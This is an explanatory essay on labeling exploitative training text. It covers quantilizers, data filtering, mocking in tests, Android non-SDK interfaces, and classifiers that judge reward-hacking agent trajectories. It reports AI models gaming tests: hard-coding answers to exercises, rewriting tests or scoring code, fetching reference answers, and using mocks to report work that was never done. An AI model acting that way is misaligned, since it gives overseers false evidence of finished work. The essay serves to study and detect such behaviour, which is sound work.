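# Why labeling training text as exploitative is hard to do consistently

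## Why would anyone label training text as exploitative?

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting very large amounts of existing text, mostly written by people, such as articles, manuals, forum posts, and computer code. Labeling training text as exploitative means marking the passages in which someone satisfies the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. Developers can then leave those passages out of training, or tag them, in the hope that the trained model will take fewer shortcuts of the same kind.

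Labeling might help because models pick up habits as well as skills from their training text. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on training data and the quality of generated code, and illustrates the connection with two short Python programs. The program in the training data fetches a weather report through urllib2, a library that Python 3 no longer includes. The model's program fetches a stock price through the same library. The review also cautions that a model's architecture, its later training and the prompt shape the output too.

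People's writing contains honest mistakes, such as outdated library calls, but it also shows them taking shortcuts on purpose, as when a programmer deletes a failing test so that a release can go out. An *exploit* is an action that technically satisfies a task, rule or test but defeats its author's purpose. When an AI system earns a high score this way without doing the intended task, researchers call it *reward hacking*. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) includes a program that a model wrote for an exercise about counting the ways to color a grid. The program returns 3 for a one-cell grid, 6 for a two-cell grid, 580986 for a five-by-five grid and 0 for everything else, without calculating any of them.

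Stronger models do this in more elaborate ways. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes models that rewrote the tests or the scoring code, or got hold of the scorer's reference answer. In other cases the finished work looks fine, and the exploit is in how the model produced it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several such exploits from software-repair tasks, including looking up the fix that the project's developers had already submitted.

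### The quantilizer

A formal reason to care how often exploits occur comes from a proposal about how an AI system should choose its actions. The standard idealized agent is a maximizer, which estimates the value of each available action and takes the best one. This goes wrong when the estimate leaves something out. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market, whose measure of value ignores market crashes. If the most profitable action would cause a crash, the system takes it anyway. The announced paper, Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, describes an agent that optimizes less strongly.

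A *quantilizer* starts with a *base distribution*, which is the set of actions or texts, with their frequencies, that a system samples from before any selection. Taylor's example is a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to perform them. The quantilizer ranks these actions from highest to lowest estimated value and keeps the top ones whose base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction *q*. It then draws one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

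*q* is a share of probability, not of the number of distinct actions. With *q* = 10%, a single excellent action that people take 4% of the time accounts for four of the ten percentage points. At *q* = 100%, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the things people sometimes do.

What makes the design interesting is a limit on how far it can depart from the base. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof. Write *D*(*a*) for the base probability of an action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions it keeps have a total base probability of *q*, so dividing each by *q* makes them add up to one:

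*Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q* for an action it keeps, and 0 for any other, so *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action.

Adding this up over all the exploits, whose base probabilities total *p*, gives *Q*(exploit) ≤ *p*/*q*.

(An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than *D*(*a*)/*q*.)

If *p* = 0.1% and *q* = 10%, then 10 out of 10,000 equally likely actions are exploits, and the quantilizer keeps the best 1,000. It takes an exploit at most 1% of the time, which happens when all 10 exploits are among those 1,000. A maximizer choosing from the same 10,000 actions takes an exploit every time if one of the 10 has the highest score.

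The bound describes the worst case, which is fairly realistic for exploits. People usually use an exploit because it scores well, so exploits should be concentrated in the part of the ranking that the quantilizer keeps.

There is also a bound on expected harm, which covers exploits that differ in how much damage they do. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor shows that the expected harm from relying on a quantilizer with *q* = 10% is at most 10 times that of sampling from the base distribution, and with *q* = 1% at most 100 times.

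### Why the base frequency matters

The bound holds even if nobody can recognize an exploit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap. The pick is very likely safe even if the picker cannot tell good apples from bad, provided only one apple in the heap is rotten.

With *q* still at 10%, exploits that make up 5% of the base distribution could make up half of what the quantilizer does. If they make up 10% or more, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. So quantilizing protects against strange actions that people almost never take, but does little against shortcuts that people take all the time. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains the underlying assumption with a teacher who may forget to mention some failures in the instructions but should not often commit them in the demonstrations. Human code and prose probably don't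 satisfy that assumption, since plenty of people hard-code an answer to get past a test.

Carey's experiments suggest that much of a quantilizer's protection against gaming comes from its base distribution, here the behavior of people who mostly played honestly. The experiments used three simulated tasks, each with a score that a system could game. In a pinball game, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Systems trained to maximize the score gamed it in all three tasks. Quantilizers, which select among the things the human players did, performed better than those systems on the measure the designer cared about. They also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in one task, at *q* = 1%, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The experiments were small,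 with five runs per setting.

Adam Jermyn reached a similar view by argument. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), the base distribution is the output of a generative model, which produces text or other content, as a language model does. Jermyn objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model exactly to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it needs a lot of computation.

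Long tasks weaken the bound further. MIRI's summary mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system quantilizes three times in a row at *q* = 10%, a particular sequence of three actions can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as in the base distribution. For a three-step exploit (read the test, copy the expected values, write a function that returns them) with a base probability of 0.1%, the upper bound is then 100%, which is no limit at all.

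Cutting *p* by a factor of ten lowers the ceiling by a factor of ten, or allows ten times stronger selection under the same ceiling. Raising *q* also lowers the ceiling, but it gives up the benefit of choosing good actions. When the base distribution comes from a language model, the obvious way to lower *p* is to change the text the model learns from.

### Removing or marking the text

First, a *labeler*, which can be a person or a model, has to mark texts as exploitative or not. Training collections are far too large to label carefully in full, so developers label a sample and use it to train a *classifier*, a program that predicts the labeler's mark for unlabeled texts.

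Developers can use the labels in two ways. *Filtering* removes texts that are labeled or predicted to be exploitative from the training set. *Conditioning* keeps those texts but marks them, so that the model can later be prompted to produce the unmarked kind.

Filtering is already routine for other kinds of content. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that most leading AI laboratories do some of it for safety. They tested filtering on medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They labeled a sample of web text, trained a classifier that needs little computation on the labels, ran it over the whole collection, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on what remained. They compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. An unfiltered model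 needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computation to match their largest token-filtered model on medical text, and about one thirtieth to match the document-filtered one.

The case for conditioning is that a model may need to know about something to avoid it. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models that saw less toxicity in training were harder to train to respond well to toxic requests, and other work that added control tokens for toxicity, which are marks of this sort, to the training data. In their own medical experiments, however, the token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. It is an open question whether exploits behave more like toxicity or medicine in this respect.

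Either way, the result depends on how well the classifier performs, and four numbers describe that. Suppose 100 texts in a collection of 10,000 are exploitative.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of texts in the collection that are exploitative under a stated definition, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. *Recall* is the share of exploitative texts that the classifier flags, 90 of 100, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate texts that the classifier flags, 495 of 9,900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are exploitative, 90 of 585, or about 15%.

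Legitimate texts outnumber exploitative ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. With 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, more than five of every six texts a classifier flags are legitimate. A developer can adjust the threshold at which the classifier flags a text. A lower threshold catches more exploitative texts but also flags more legitimate ones, so recall rises and precision falls.

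If the developer removes all 585 flagged texts, 495 of them legitimate, 10 exploits remain among 9,415 texts, and prevalence falls from 1% to about 0.1%. If the trained model produced exploits exactly as often as they appear in its training text, a quantilizer on top of it with *q* = 10% would have at most a 10% chance of producing an exploit without the filtering and at most about a 1% chance with it. That is a big assumption, because the bound depends on what the model samples, and a model's outputs do not simply match the proportions in its training data.

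### Ordinary training has no such ceiling

Developers usually train a model on text and then often apply reinforcement learning, rather than building a quantilizer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The text-trained model serves as the base distribution, and the scoring does the selecting. Unlike in a quantilizer, the selection repeats for hundreds of steps, each starting from the result of the one before, and nothing limits the total increase in an attempt's probability to a factor of 1/*q*. An exploit that starts in one attempt in a thousand can end up in most of them.

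There is still a reason to lower *p*, because training can only reward an exploit that the model has tried. At *p* = 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem is an exploit is about 1.6%. With 64 attempts, it is about 6%. Deng and colleagues varied the number of attempts over this range in 325 training runs on programming exercises, and found that more attempts per problem could make hacking take over sooner. Lowering *p* to 0.01% makes exploits ten times rarer but does not prevent the model from discovering them. One of the study's two sets of exercises has 992 problems, so 16 attempts at each would produce 15,872 attempts, with one or two expected exploits.

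The starting frequency is a poor guide to what happens after that. Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach that point earlier, and the same starting model could reach it at very different times, depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and chance. In the exercises that tempted models to hard-code answers, clear hard-coding was at first much rarer than other wrong programs that happened to pass the visible tests, but it eventually took over. Cleaner text may well help, since *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that hacks in about 1.2% of fine-tuning examples were enough to prime several models for later hacking. But nobody can compute from *p* how much it will help, unlike with a quantilizer.

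Both the quantilizer and the looser hope behind filtering assume that somebody can tell which texts are exploitative. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from, and MIRI's announcement concedes that quantilization depends strongly on how one specifies the base. Curating the base by hand addresses these concerns only if the curator can sort the texts. The table above assumed a division into 100 exploitative texts and 9,900 legitimate ones, but a broader definition of an exploit would change every number in it, along with *p*. Rathi and Radford could write down what they counted as medical and look for it in the text, but an exploit is a mismatch between what somebody did and what somebody else wanted, so a reader has to know both to label one.

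## How can the same action be legitimate in one place and an exploit in another?

Programmers often test one part of a program by replacing the parts it depends on with *mocks*, stand-ins that return answers the programmer chose in advance. Mocking is routine in professional software, but it is also an easy way to get a passing test for something that doesn't work, and the code can be identical in both cases.

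### Six lines of test code

Suppose an online shop has a function named checkout(), which charges a customer through an outside payment service and then marks the order as paid. A test of it in Python might look like this:

```python
def test_checkout_marks_order_as_paid():
    payments = Mock()
    payments.charge.return_value = "approved"
    order = Order(total=40)
    checkout(order, payments)
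    assert order.status == "paid"
```

The second line creates the mock, and the third makes it return "approved" for every attempted card charge. The fifth line runs the shop's real checkout code with the mock in place of the payment service, and the last line checks that the order now counts as paid. The test charges no card and sends nothing over the network.

If a colleague has asked for a test that checkout() updates the order once a payment goes through, these lines are a good answer. They would catch a version of checkout() that didn't update the order, they run in a fraction of a second, and they give the same result every time. The programmer could also test a refused card, which is hard to arrange with a real bank, by putting "declined" in the third line and changing the expected status in the last.

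Now suppose the colleague has instead asked the programmer to connect the shop to the real payment service and add a test showing that payments work. The programmer writes no connection, submits the same six lines and reports that the payment test passes. It does pass, but it would pass whether or not the real service worked. The colleague has the passing test, which is easy to check at a glance, but the shop still cannot take money.

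However, the same six lines would be a fair test of a fix to checkout() if somebody had already written a working connection and payments failed only because checkout() ignored the answer "approved".

### How programmers decide what to mock

In *To Mock or Not To Mock?* (2017), Spadini, Aniche and colleagues studied how developers make this choice. They collected the dependencies (the components a test uses) from the tests of four Java systems: the code-checking tool Sonarqube, the Spring and VRaptor frameworks, and Alura, a commercial e-learning system. They examined a sample of 2,178 dependencies by hand, interviewed one developer each from three of the systems, and surveyed 105 developers.

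Their opening example is a Sonarqube class named IssueChangeDao, which handles database access for changes to issues. Four sets of tests use it, two with the real class and two with a mock:

| What the test is for | IssueChangeDao | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a web service together with the components behind it | Real | The web service needs a live database |
| Checking IssueChangeDao itself | Real | A mock would leave nothing to test |
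| Checking another class that uses it | Mock | Only the other class is in question |
| Checking a second such class | Mock | Only that class is in question |

All four choices make sense, even though IssueChangeDao is the same in each case. The class is not unusual. Across the four systems, 650 components appeared both as mocks and as real implementations, which is about 70% of all the components that developers mocked.

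The kind of component matters somewhat. In the sample, developers mocked about 70% of databases, web services and other external dependencies, but only 36% of the classes that hold a system's own business rules, and very few of Java's standard libraries. Mocks made up 39% of the sample but less than 7% of all dependencies, so these figures are useful for comparing kinds of component but are not overall rates. In the survey, about 82% of developers said they always or almost always mock web services. A payment service is a web service, so most of them would write the six lines.

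Spadini and colleagues compared classes that developers usually mocked with classes that they usually didn't, and found negligible differences in complexity and in how many other classes each one depended on. In interviews, developers said they mock a component when it is slow or hard to set up (one interviewee's database tests take 40 minutes) and when they are testing something else. They use the real component when they are testing the connection to it. Spring's lead developer explained that if they mocked that, "then we wouldn't know if it actually works." The six lines are a bad answer to the second request for the same reason.

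The researchers also searched all of the roughly 38,000 dependencies for tests that mocked the class they were testing, and found none. A program can check for violations of this firm norm, but it would not catch the bad case here, because the six lines test checkout(), which is real. The mock replaces what the request was about, and the request is not in the test file.

Experienced developers also disagree about when to mock. Two of the three interviewees prefer to mock file access, while the third doesn't because Alura's developers favor testing components together. The third developer could not remember finding a bug with mocks and suspected that they hide design problems. Someone with that view would probably find more mocks suspicious than the other two.

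### Do AI agents mock too much?

AI coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision, add mocks more often than other contributors do. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) analyzed about 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes to a program) from 2025 in 2,168 code repositories. Of the commits that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. They identified agents by the names of each commit's authors and co-authors, so commits made with uncredited AI help were counted as non-agent commits.

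The gap is smaller among commits within the same repository. In the 179 repositories where agents were most active, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for others, a small effect. In 282 repositories with less agent activity, it was 27% for agents and 24% for others, a negligible effect.

Hora and Robbes read this as possible overuse. Tests with mocks may be easier to generate automatically, but they are worse at showing that real components work together. Their concern is test quality rather than cheating, which their method could not have detected. It counted every commit that introduced a name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", so it would count both versions of the payment test, once each.

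Overusing mocks and exploiting them are different failings, although both show up as mocks in the test code. An agent that mocks out of habit when the real object would have been fine has written a weaker test than it could have, while one that mocks the service it was supposed to connect gets credit for work it did not do. If a developer treated the ten-point gap as a count of exploits, nearly all of the tests counted might be like the ones for IssueChangeDao.

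### Undocumented features in Android

Rules about mocking are mostly customs, but Google publishes its rules for apps on Android, its operating system for phones, and revises them with each version. App developers get an official software development kit (SDK), a documented set of functions that their apps may call. Android contains many more functions, called non-SDK interfaces, which Google intends for its own use or does not promise to keep. An app that calls one gets a result in a way that Android's designers never offered, which sounds rather like exploiting a loophole.

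Most Android apps also call non-SDK interfaces. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Android Non-SDK APIs*, scanned 79,493 apps and found that between 85.5% and 89.2% did so, depending on the Android version the app targeted. Developers mostly wanted functions that the SDK lacked. For example, the official function for finding a phone's external storage could not list every memory card, but an internal one could. Some developers may not have known that their apps used these interfaces. An update to the Opera app included an advertising library that used an internal function to read the battery's capacity.

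The researchers also scanned 10,029 malicious apps and found that 61% used non-SDK interfaces, so these calls were, if anything, more common in ordinary apps. The comparison is rough, because the malicious apps targeted older versions of Android and the scanning tool misses some calls. Still, an undocumented call is not a sign of bad intent.

One internal function, currentActivityThread(), was among the ten most used in both malicious and benign apps. It gives an app access to the object that represents its main thread. Some malicious apps used it as a step in loading harmful code without antivirus software noticing. Benign apps used it, among other things, to stop Android 9 from showing a compatibility warning. Yang and colleagues describe this as improving the user's experience. A strict labeler could dispute that the use was benign, because Google meant users to see the warning and the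 developer removed it without telling them.

Labeling is hard partly because an app has to satisfy more than one party. Google restricts non-SDK interfaces to reduce crashes for users and emergency releases for developers. An app that uses an internal function to find all of a phone's memory cards goes against Google's advice but does what its user wants. Whether it defeats "the author's purpose" depends on whether "the author" means whoever wrote the system or whoever asked for the app.

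### The rules moved

Before Google restricted these interfaces, its app store tolerated their use. Li, Bissyandé and colleagues (2017), in *Accessing inaccessible android APIs*, tracked them through 17 Android releases and found that a few eventually became public while most disappeared. From Android 9 onward, Google sorted them into lists with different degrees of restriction and kept moving them between lists. Yang and colleagues counted 467 interfaces that went from officially permitted to unsupported between Android 9 and Android 10, and 197 that went the other way.

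The function endCall(), which hangs up a phone call, shows why such moves happen. Call-blocking apps and companion apps for wearable devices need to reject calls, and they used to do it through an older function that lacked permission checks. Gunn's change to Android's source code, *Make TelecomManager#endCall a public API*, gave them an official way, on the reasoning that an app with permission to answer a call should be able to end one. Yang and colleagues report that endCall() was public in Android 9 and on the unsupported list in Android 10, but Google's reference page, Android Developers' *TelecomManager*, still lists it as a public method, deprecated since Android 10, and recommends newer interfaces instead. Hanging up a call from an app therefore went from a workaround to an official feature to something Google discourages.

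Android Developers' *Restrictions on non-SDK interfaces* currently divides these interfaces into those that no ordinary app may use, those that an app may use only if it targets an old enough version of Android, and unsupported ones that any app may use at its own risk, since Google can change them without notice. The same call on the same phone can therefore be allowed for one app and forbidden for another because their developers declared different target versions. Some apps that come with the phone's system are exempt from the restrictions. Google also accepts requests to make an interface public, and it acknowledges in Android Developers' *Updates to non-SDK interface restrictions in Android 16* that some apps have "valid use cases" for interfaces outside the kit.

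Android 17 has since broken a fairly respectable use of undocumented internals. In February 2026, Barack and Munger announced a new design for MessageQueue, the component that holds an app's waiting tasks, in *Under the hood*. Developers had sometimes read one of its private fields to see which tasks were pending. According to Android Developers' *MessageQueue behavior change guidance*, the field still exists for apps that target Android 17, but it is always empty. The change also breaks earlier versions of Espresso, a common library for testing what appears on an app's screen, which relied on these internals to tell when the app was idle. Newer versions use an official interface instead. In a similar restriction, apps that target Android 17 can no longer alter certain fields that their code declares constant, according to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*.

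A labeler who marked every use of private fields as exploitative would have flagged Espresso, a standard testing tool. But approving Espresso's method because everybody used it would mean approving code that no longer works.

### Five circumstances that decide the label

In both examples, the label depends on the purpose of the task, what the person had permission to do, whether they disclosed what they did, who relied on the result, and the date. In the payment test, these can be changed one at a time.

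In the exploit, a colleague has asked for a connection to the real payment service. The programmer adds the six lines and notes in the project's log that the payment test passes. The colleague reads the note and marks the job as done, although nobody has written the connection. Each row of the table changes only one circumstance.

| What changes | New circumstance | What the six lines are now |
|---|---|---|
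| Purpose | The colleague asked for a test of how checkout() updates orders | An ordinary test |
| Permission | The colleague had agreed to accept a mock until the company signs its contract with the payment service | An agreed stopgap |
| Disclosure | The note adds that the test uses a mock and that the connection does not exist yet | Honest, unfinished work |
| Reliance | Only the programmer reads the note, as a reminder of what works so far | A step in the work |
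| Date | The programmer wrote the lines a year earlier, before the payment service had opened | A placeholder |

Any one of these changes is enough to remove the exploit label, even when the other four circumstances still suggest an exploit. Turning the legitimate test of checkout() into an exploit is harder, because a change of purpose is the only single change that reliably does it.

**Purpose** matters most, which fits what Spadini and colleagues heard from developers. A request can have more than one purpose, though. If the colleague wants the payment service connected and also wants proof that orders update correctly, the six lines are a proper part of the job. They become an exploit only when they replace the rest of it. Google has started to build purpose into its permissions. *Advanced Protection Mode in Android 17 prevents apps from misusing Accessibility Services* (Paganini, 2026)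 describes a security setting that blocks apps from using an interface meant for helping people with disabilities, unless the app is designed to help them.

Two well-run projects can set opposite rules for the same action. Hora and Robbes quote the instructions that browser-use's maintainers give to coding agents: "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!" The only exception is the language model. Home-assistant's maintainers tell agents to mock external services. Agents followed both sets of instructions fairly well. They added mocks in 61 of their 87 test commits to home-assistant's main repository, but in only five commits to browser-use, two of which seem to have broken the rule.

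The six lines would be welcome in home-assistant but would break the rules in browser-use. Breaking a rule is not necessarily an exploit, since someone who mocks a payment service despite a plain ban has not met even the letter of the rule. Some labelers would still call it an exploit because the programmer made the test pass by forbidden means. Most projects state no rule about mocking, so what an agent may mock there is a matter of custom. Hora and Robbes searched GitHub in October 2025 for the instruction files that developers write for the agent Claude Code. Of about 112,000 files, 102,000 mentioned tests and only 13,000 mentioned mocks.

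**Disclosure** matters when the reader would otherwise believe something false. A comment pointing out the mock adds nothing in the ordinary test of checkout(), where any programmer would expect a mock, but in the connection task it separates unfinished work from faked work. The comment only helps if somebody reads it. When a program scores an AI agent by whether its tests pass, the comment does not change the score, so training rewards the mock just as much as it would without the comment.

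A test can mislead someone without anyone misusing it, because people rely on the same result for different things. The shop's programmers take a passing test as evidence about checkout(), while a manager who sees the same green check mark may conclude that customers can pay. A programmer who wrote the test for colleagues has not exploited the manager's mistake, but arguably has if they knew how the manager would read the result and counted on it.

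**The date** matters mostly because other circumstances change over time, as they did for endCall(). It can also change how much a test proves. Suppose the payment company starts answering "succeeded" instead of "approved". The real checkout stops working, but the six lines still pass because the mock still returns "approved". Developers in Spadini and colleagues' study named keeping mocks up to date with the real components as one of the main difficulties of using them. Nobody has cheated at this point, but a programmer who noticed the change and still cited the test as proof that the checkout works would be cheating.

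Judging old material by new rules produces errors. Yang and colleagues used the Android 9 list to scan apps made for earlier versions, and they warn that some of the calls they counted may have been official when the developers wrote them. They removed these errors by hand, but only for the ten interfaces that malicious apps used most. Training text has the same problem on a larger scale because it mixes code written over many years under many sets of rules.

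A single circumstance can make an action legitimate, so a labeler has to judge several correctly to identify an exploit. If a labeler judges each of the four circumstances other than the date correctly 90% of the time, independently, and marks a text only when all four point to an exploit, it would catch 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of true exploits and miss the other third. Among legitimate texts that differ from an exploit in just one of these circumstances, it would wrongly mark 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 7%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since someone who misunderstands what a task was for will probably also misjudge what was allowed.

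## How much of what decides the label can be seen in the text?

A labeler can judge purpose, permission, disclosure and reliance correctly 90% of the time only if there is evidence to judge them from. Many training documents omit some of this evidence entirely, which sets a lower limit on the error of any classifier that reads only the document.

### What a training document leaves out

In the payment example, the colleague's request would normally be in a ticket, an entry in the project's list of bugs and tasks. A training set made of code files includes the test file but not the ticket. GitHub keeps tickets (called issues) separate from proposed code changes (called pull requests), even when both are public. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) describes linking them as a step in building a training set.

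The request is hard to work out from the code. *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026) notes that a language model given only a code change describes what changed but misses the problem that prompted it. Given the six lines, a model might write "adds a checkout test with a mock payment service", which is true of both the ordinary test and the exploit.

Some collections restore part of the context. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a training set of 74 million commits, each with its message, the project's README file, its directory structure and five related files. A README might include a note that the payment connection doesn't exist yet. However, the person whose conduct is in question wrote the commit message. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026) recommends that training data for automated code review also include earlier discussion,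 code from elsewhere in the project and the project's conventions, but says some cases would probably still lack necessary information.

Forum answers have a similar problem. Suppose someone asks how to get past a failing test and is told to skip it. That is good advice if the test checks a feature that no longer exists, but it helps with an exploit if the asker is supposed to show that the tested feature works. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of labeled web documents, has labels for incomplete content, such as truncated snippets and missing data. These labels can identify a page that lost part of its text, but not a question whose author never explained the situation.

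Long documents can also lose context when developers cut them up. The task may be in the first piece of an agent's trajectory and the exploit in the fifth. Unlike a ticket that nobody collected, this context is easy to restore. Developers often join training documents end to end and cut the result at regular intervals. According to *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024), most of the documents cut this way are short enough to fit in one training sequence, and packing them more carefully avoids those cuts while adding less than 0.003% to the number of sequences. When METR (2025) tested classifiers on MALT, its dataset of labeled agent trajectories, it repeated the first five messages in every piece so that the task stayed visible.

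### The lowest possible error

Let *h*(*x*) be the fraction of the situations behind a text *x* that are exploits. If a classifier labels *x* an exploit, it is wrong in a fraction 1 − *h*(*x*) of those situations. If it labels *x* legitimate, it is wrong in a fraction *h*(*x*). It cannot do better than the smaller of the two, so averaging over all texts gives

lowest possible average error = mean of min(*h*(*x*), 1 − *h*(*x*)).

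Statisticians call this the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) cites a 1968 work by Cover for the formula.

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 identical copies of the six lines, and 300 of them come from exploits. Labeling them all legitimate gives 300 errors, and labeling them all exploits gives 700. Flagging a random 30% would, on average, miss 210 exploits and flag 210 legitimate copies, for 420 errors. The lowest possible error rate on these copies is therefore 30%. If they make up a tenth of the collection and every other text is unambiguous, the lowest possible error rate for the whole collection is 3%.

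The average error understates the problem for a filter, because the strategy with the lowest error on these snippets, labeling everything legitimate, catches no exploits. Since the copies are identical, any rule that flags 90% of the exploits also flags about 90% of the legitimate copies.

Suppose the classifier also gets the tickets. Of the 1,000 copies, 400 respond to a request for a working payment connection, and 270 of those are exploits. The other 600 include only 30 exploits. Flagging the 400 gives 130 false positives and 30 misses, an error rate of 16%. The filter still catches 90% of the exploits but now removes only 19% of the legitimate copies.

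Extra context can lower the minimum error any classifier could reach but cannot raise it, though a particular classifier may still fail to use that context. In work on security flaws, *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) found that naively adding surrounding code did not effectively solve the problem.

### What more labels can fix

More labels reduce a different kind of error, which comes from learning from too few examples. Suppose a classifier learns from five copies of the snippet, correctly labeled by people who knew the circumstances. About 16% of the time, at least three of the five will be exploits. A classifier that follows the majority will then call every copy an exploit and be wrong for 70% of them. With 500 labels, it would almost certainly learn that most copies are legitimate, and its error would fall to 30%. Further labels would make the estimate of that 30% more precise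 but wouldn't reduce the error.

Developers can try to estimate the minimum error by collecting several labels for each text and using the share of "exploit" labels in place of *h*(*x*). Ushio and colleagues prove that, on average, this estimate is too low or at best correct, even when the labels are independent draws with the right probabilities. With one label per text, the estimate is always zero. With three labels for each copy of the six lines, it averages 21% instead of the true 30%.

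The labels may also have the wrong probabilities. If labelers read only the six lines, they might all call them an ordinary test, and the estimated minimum error would be zero however many labelers took part. The estimate can also be too high. Ushio and colleagues discuss photographs that people labeled after the pictures had been shrunk. The labelers' uncertainty implied a higher minimum error than an image classifier had achieved.

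### How often does the answer lie outside the text?

Researchers have studied the same question for security flaws, measuring how often a piece of code is enough to identify one. A function that divides by one of its inputs will crash if that input is zero, but someone reading only the function can't tell whether the rest of the program rules out zero.

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) sampled 300 functions that three datasets label as vulnerable. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours checking them and confirmed that 151 were vulnerable. They needed information from outside the function to identify each one. They also examined 90 functions labeled secure and, for 82 of them, could construct a setting in which the function would be vulnerable.

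*Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure. A language model reviewed 138 vulnerable functions, along with a summary of each known flaw, and classified 99 of them (72%) as needing evidence from outside the function. In 60% of those 99 cases, the evidence was in a function that the vulnerable one calls.

These studies show that context often matters, but they don't show how low a classifier's error rate could be without it. If a function would be vulnerable in one program out of a hundred, its label depends on context, but a classifier that always calls it secure would be wrong only 1% of the time.

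Classifiers can also score well for the wrong reasons. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect security flaws from word counts alone, ignoring how the words fit together. On one dataset its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86%, compared with 96% for the best published method. It scored 62% on a second dataset, compared with 68%, and 11% on a third, compared with 48%. A developer who saw only the 86% might conclude that the classifier could recognize security flaws.

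For ordinary prose, the closest parallel is probably the labeling of abusive language. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowdworkers label 8,018 tweets both with and without the preceding conversation. The crowdworkers labeled 18% abusive without the conversation and 10% with it. One tweet looked like somebody angrily ending a phone call, but was a joke in reply to another user's tweet. The correlation between swearing and the abusive label fell from 0.77 without the conversation to 0.39 with it.

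Context can make a text look more innocent or less. In an experiment with 250 Wikipedia comments, *Toxicity Detection* (2020) found that context made nine comments look more toxic and four less. Context would probably shift exploit labels in both directions too. For example, a ticket can show that a suspicious mock was fine, or that an ordinary-looking one replaced work someone had requested.

### Agent trajectories without the commentary

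An agent's trajectory has much more context than a code file, since it includes the task and usually the agent's own commentary. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), Bercovich, Segal and colleagues tested how much a classifier depends on that commentary. They assembled 331 command-line tasks whose automatic checks an agent can cheat. They told three models to look for ways to pass the checks without solving the tasks as intended, and collected 3,632 successful hacks. For comparison, they used 2,352 trajectories in which the models were not given that instruction and solved tasks honestly.

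GPT-5.4, which was also one of the three models, then rated how suspicious each trajectory was. It read the hacks in three versions:

| Version | What the judge could read | Hacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything, including the instruction to hack | 82% |
| Sanitized | No instruction, and the agent's prose reworded to avoid explicit mentions of hacking | 62% |
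| Stripped | No instruction and no prose from the agent, only its commands and their results | 44% |

In the earlier example of 10,000 texts with 100 exploits, if recall fell from 82% to 44%, precision would fall from about 14% to 8%, because there would still be 495 false positives.

The 82% is inflated because the instruction to hack appears only in the hacks, and exploits in web text do not always come with such an instruction. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) found that a classifier could separate hacks from other trajectories using only word counts from the first two steps. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen legitimate trajectory, was about 0.97. GPT-5.4 also reached 0.97 when given the whole original trajectory.

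The sanitized version removes the instruction, but Belenky and colleagues found that 34% of these trajectories still mentioned the assignment, for example by calling the agent an authorized "Red Team" tester. Those mentions may not have helped the judge much. When they dropped those trajectories and ran GPT-5.4 on 223 of the remaining hacks, it caught 71%, compared with 62% originally. The difference could come from which trajectories were left or from how they ran the judge.

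The 44% is also an imperfect measure of what actions reveal. The honest trajectories have exactly the same average score in all three comparisons, which suggests that Bercovich and colleagues edited only the hacks. If so, the judge compared hacks without commentary to honest work with commentary.

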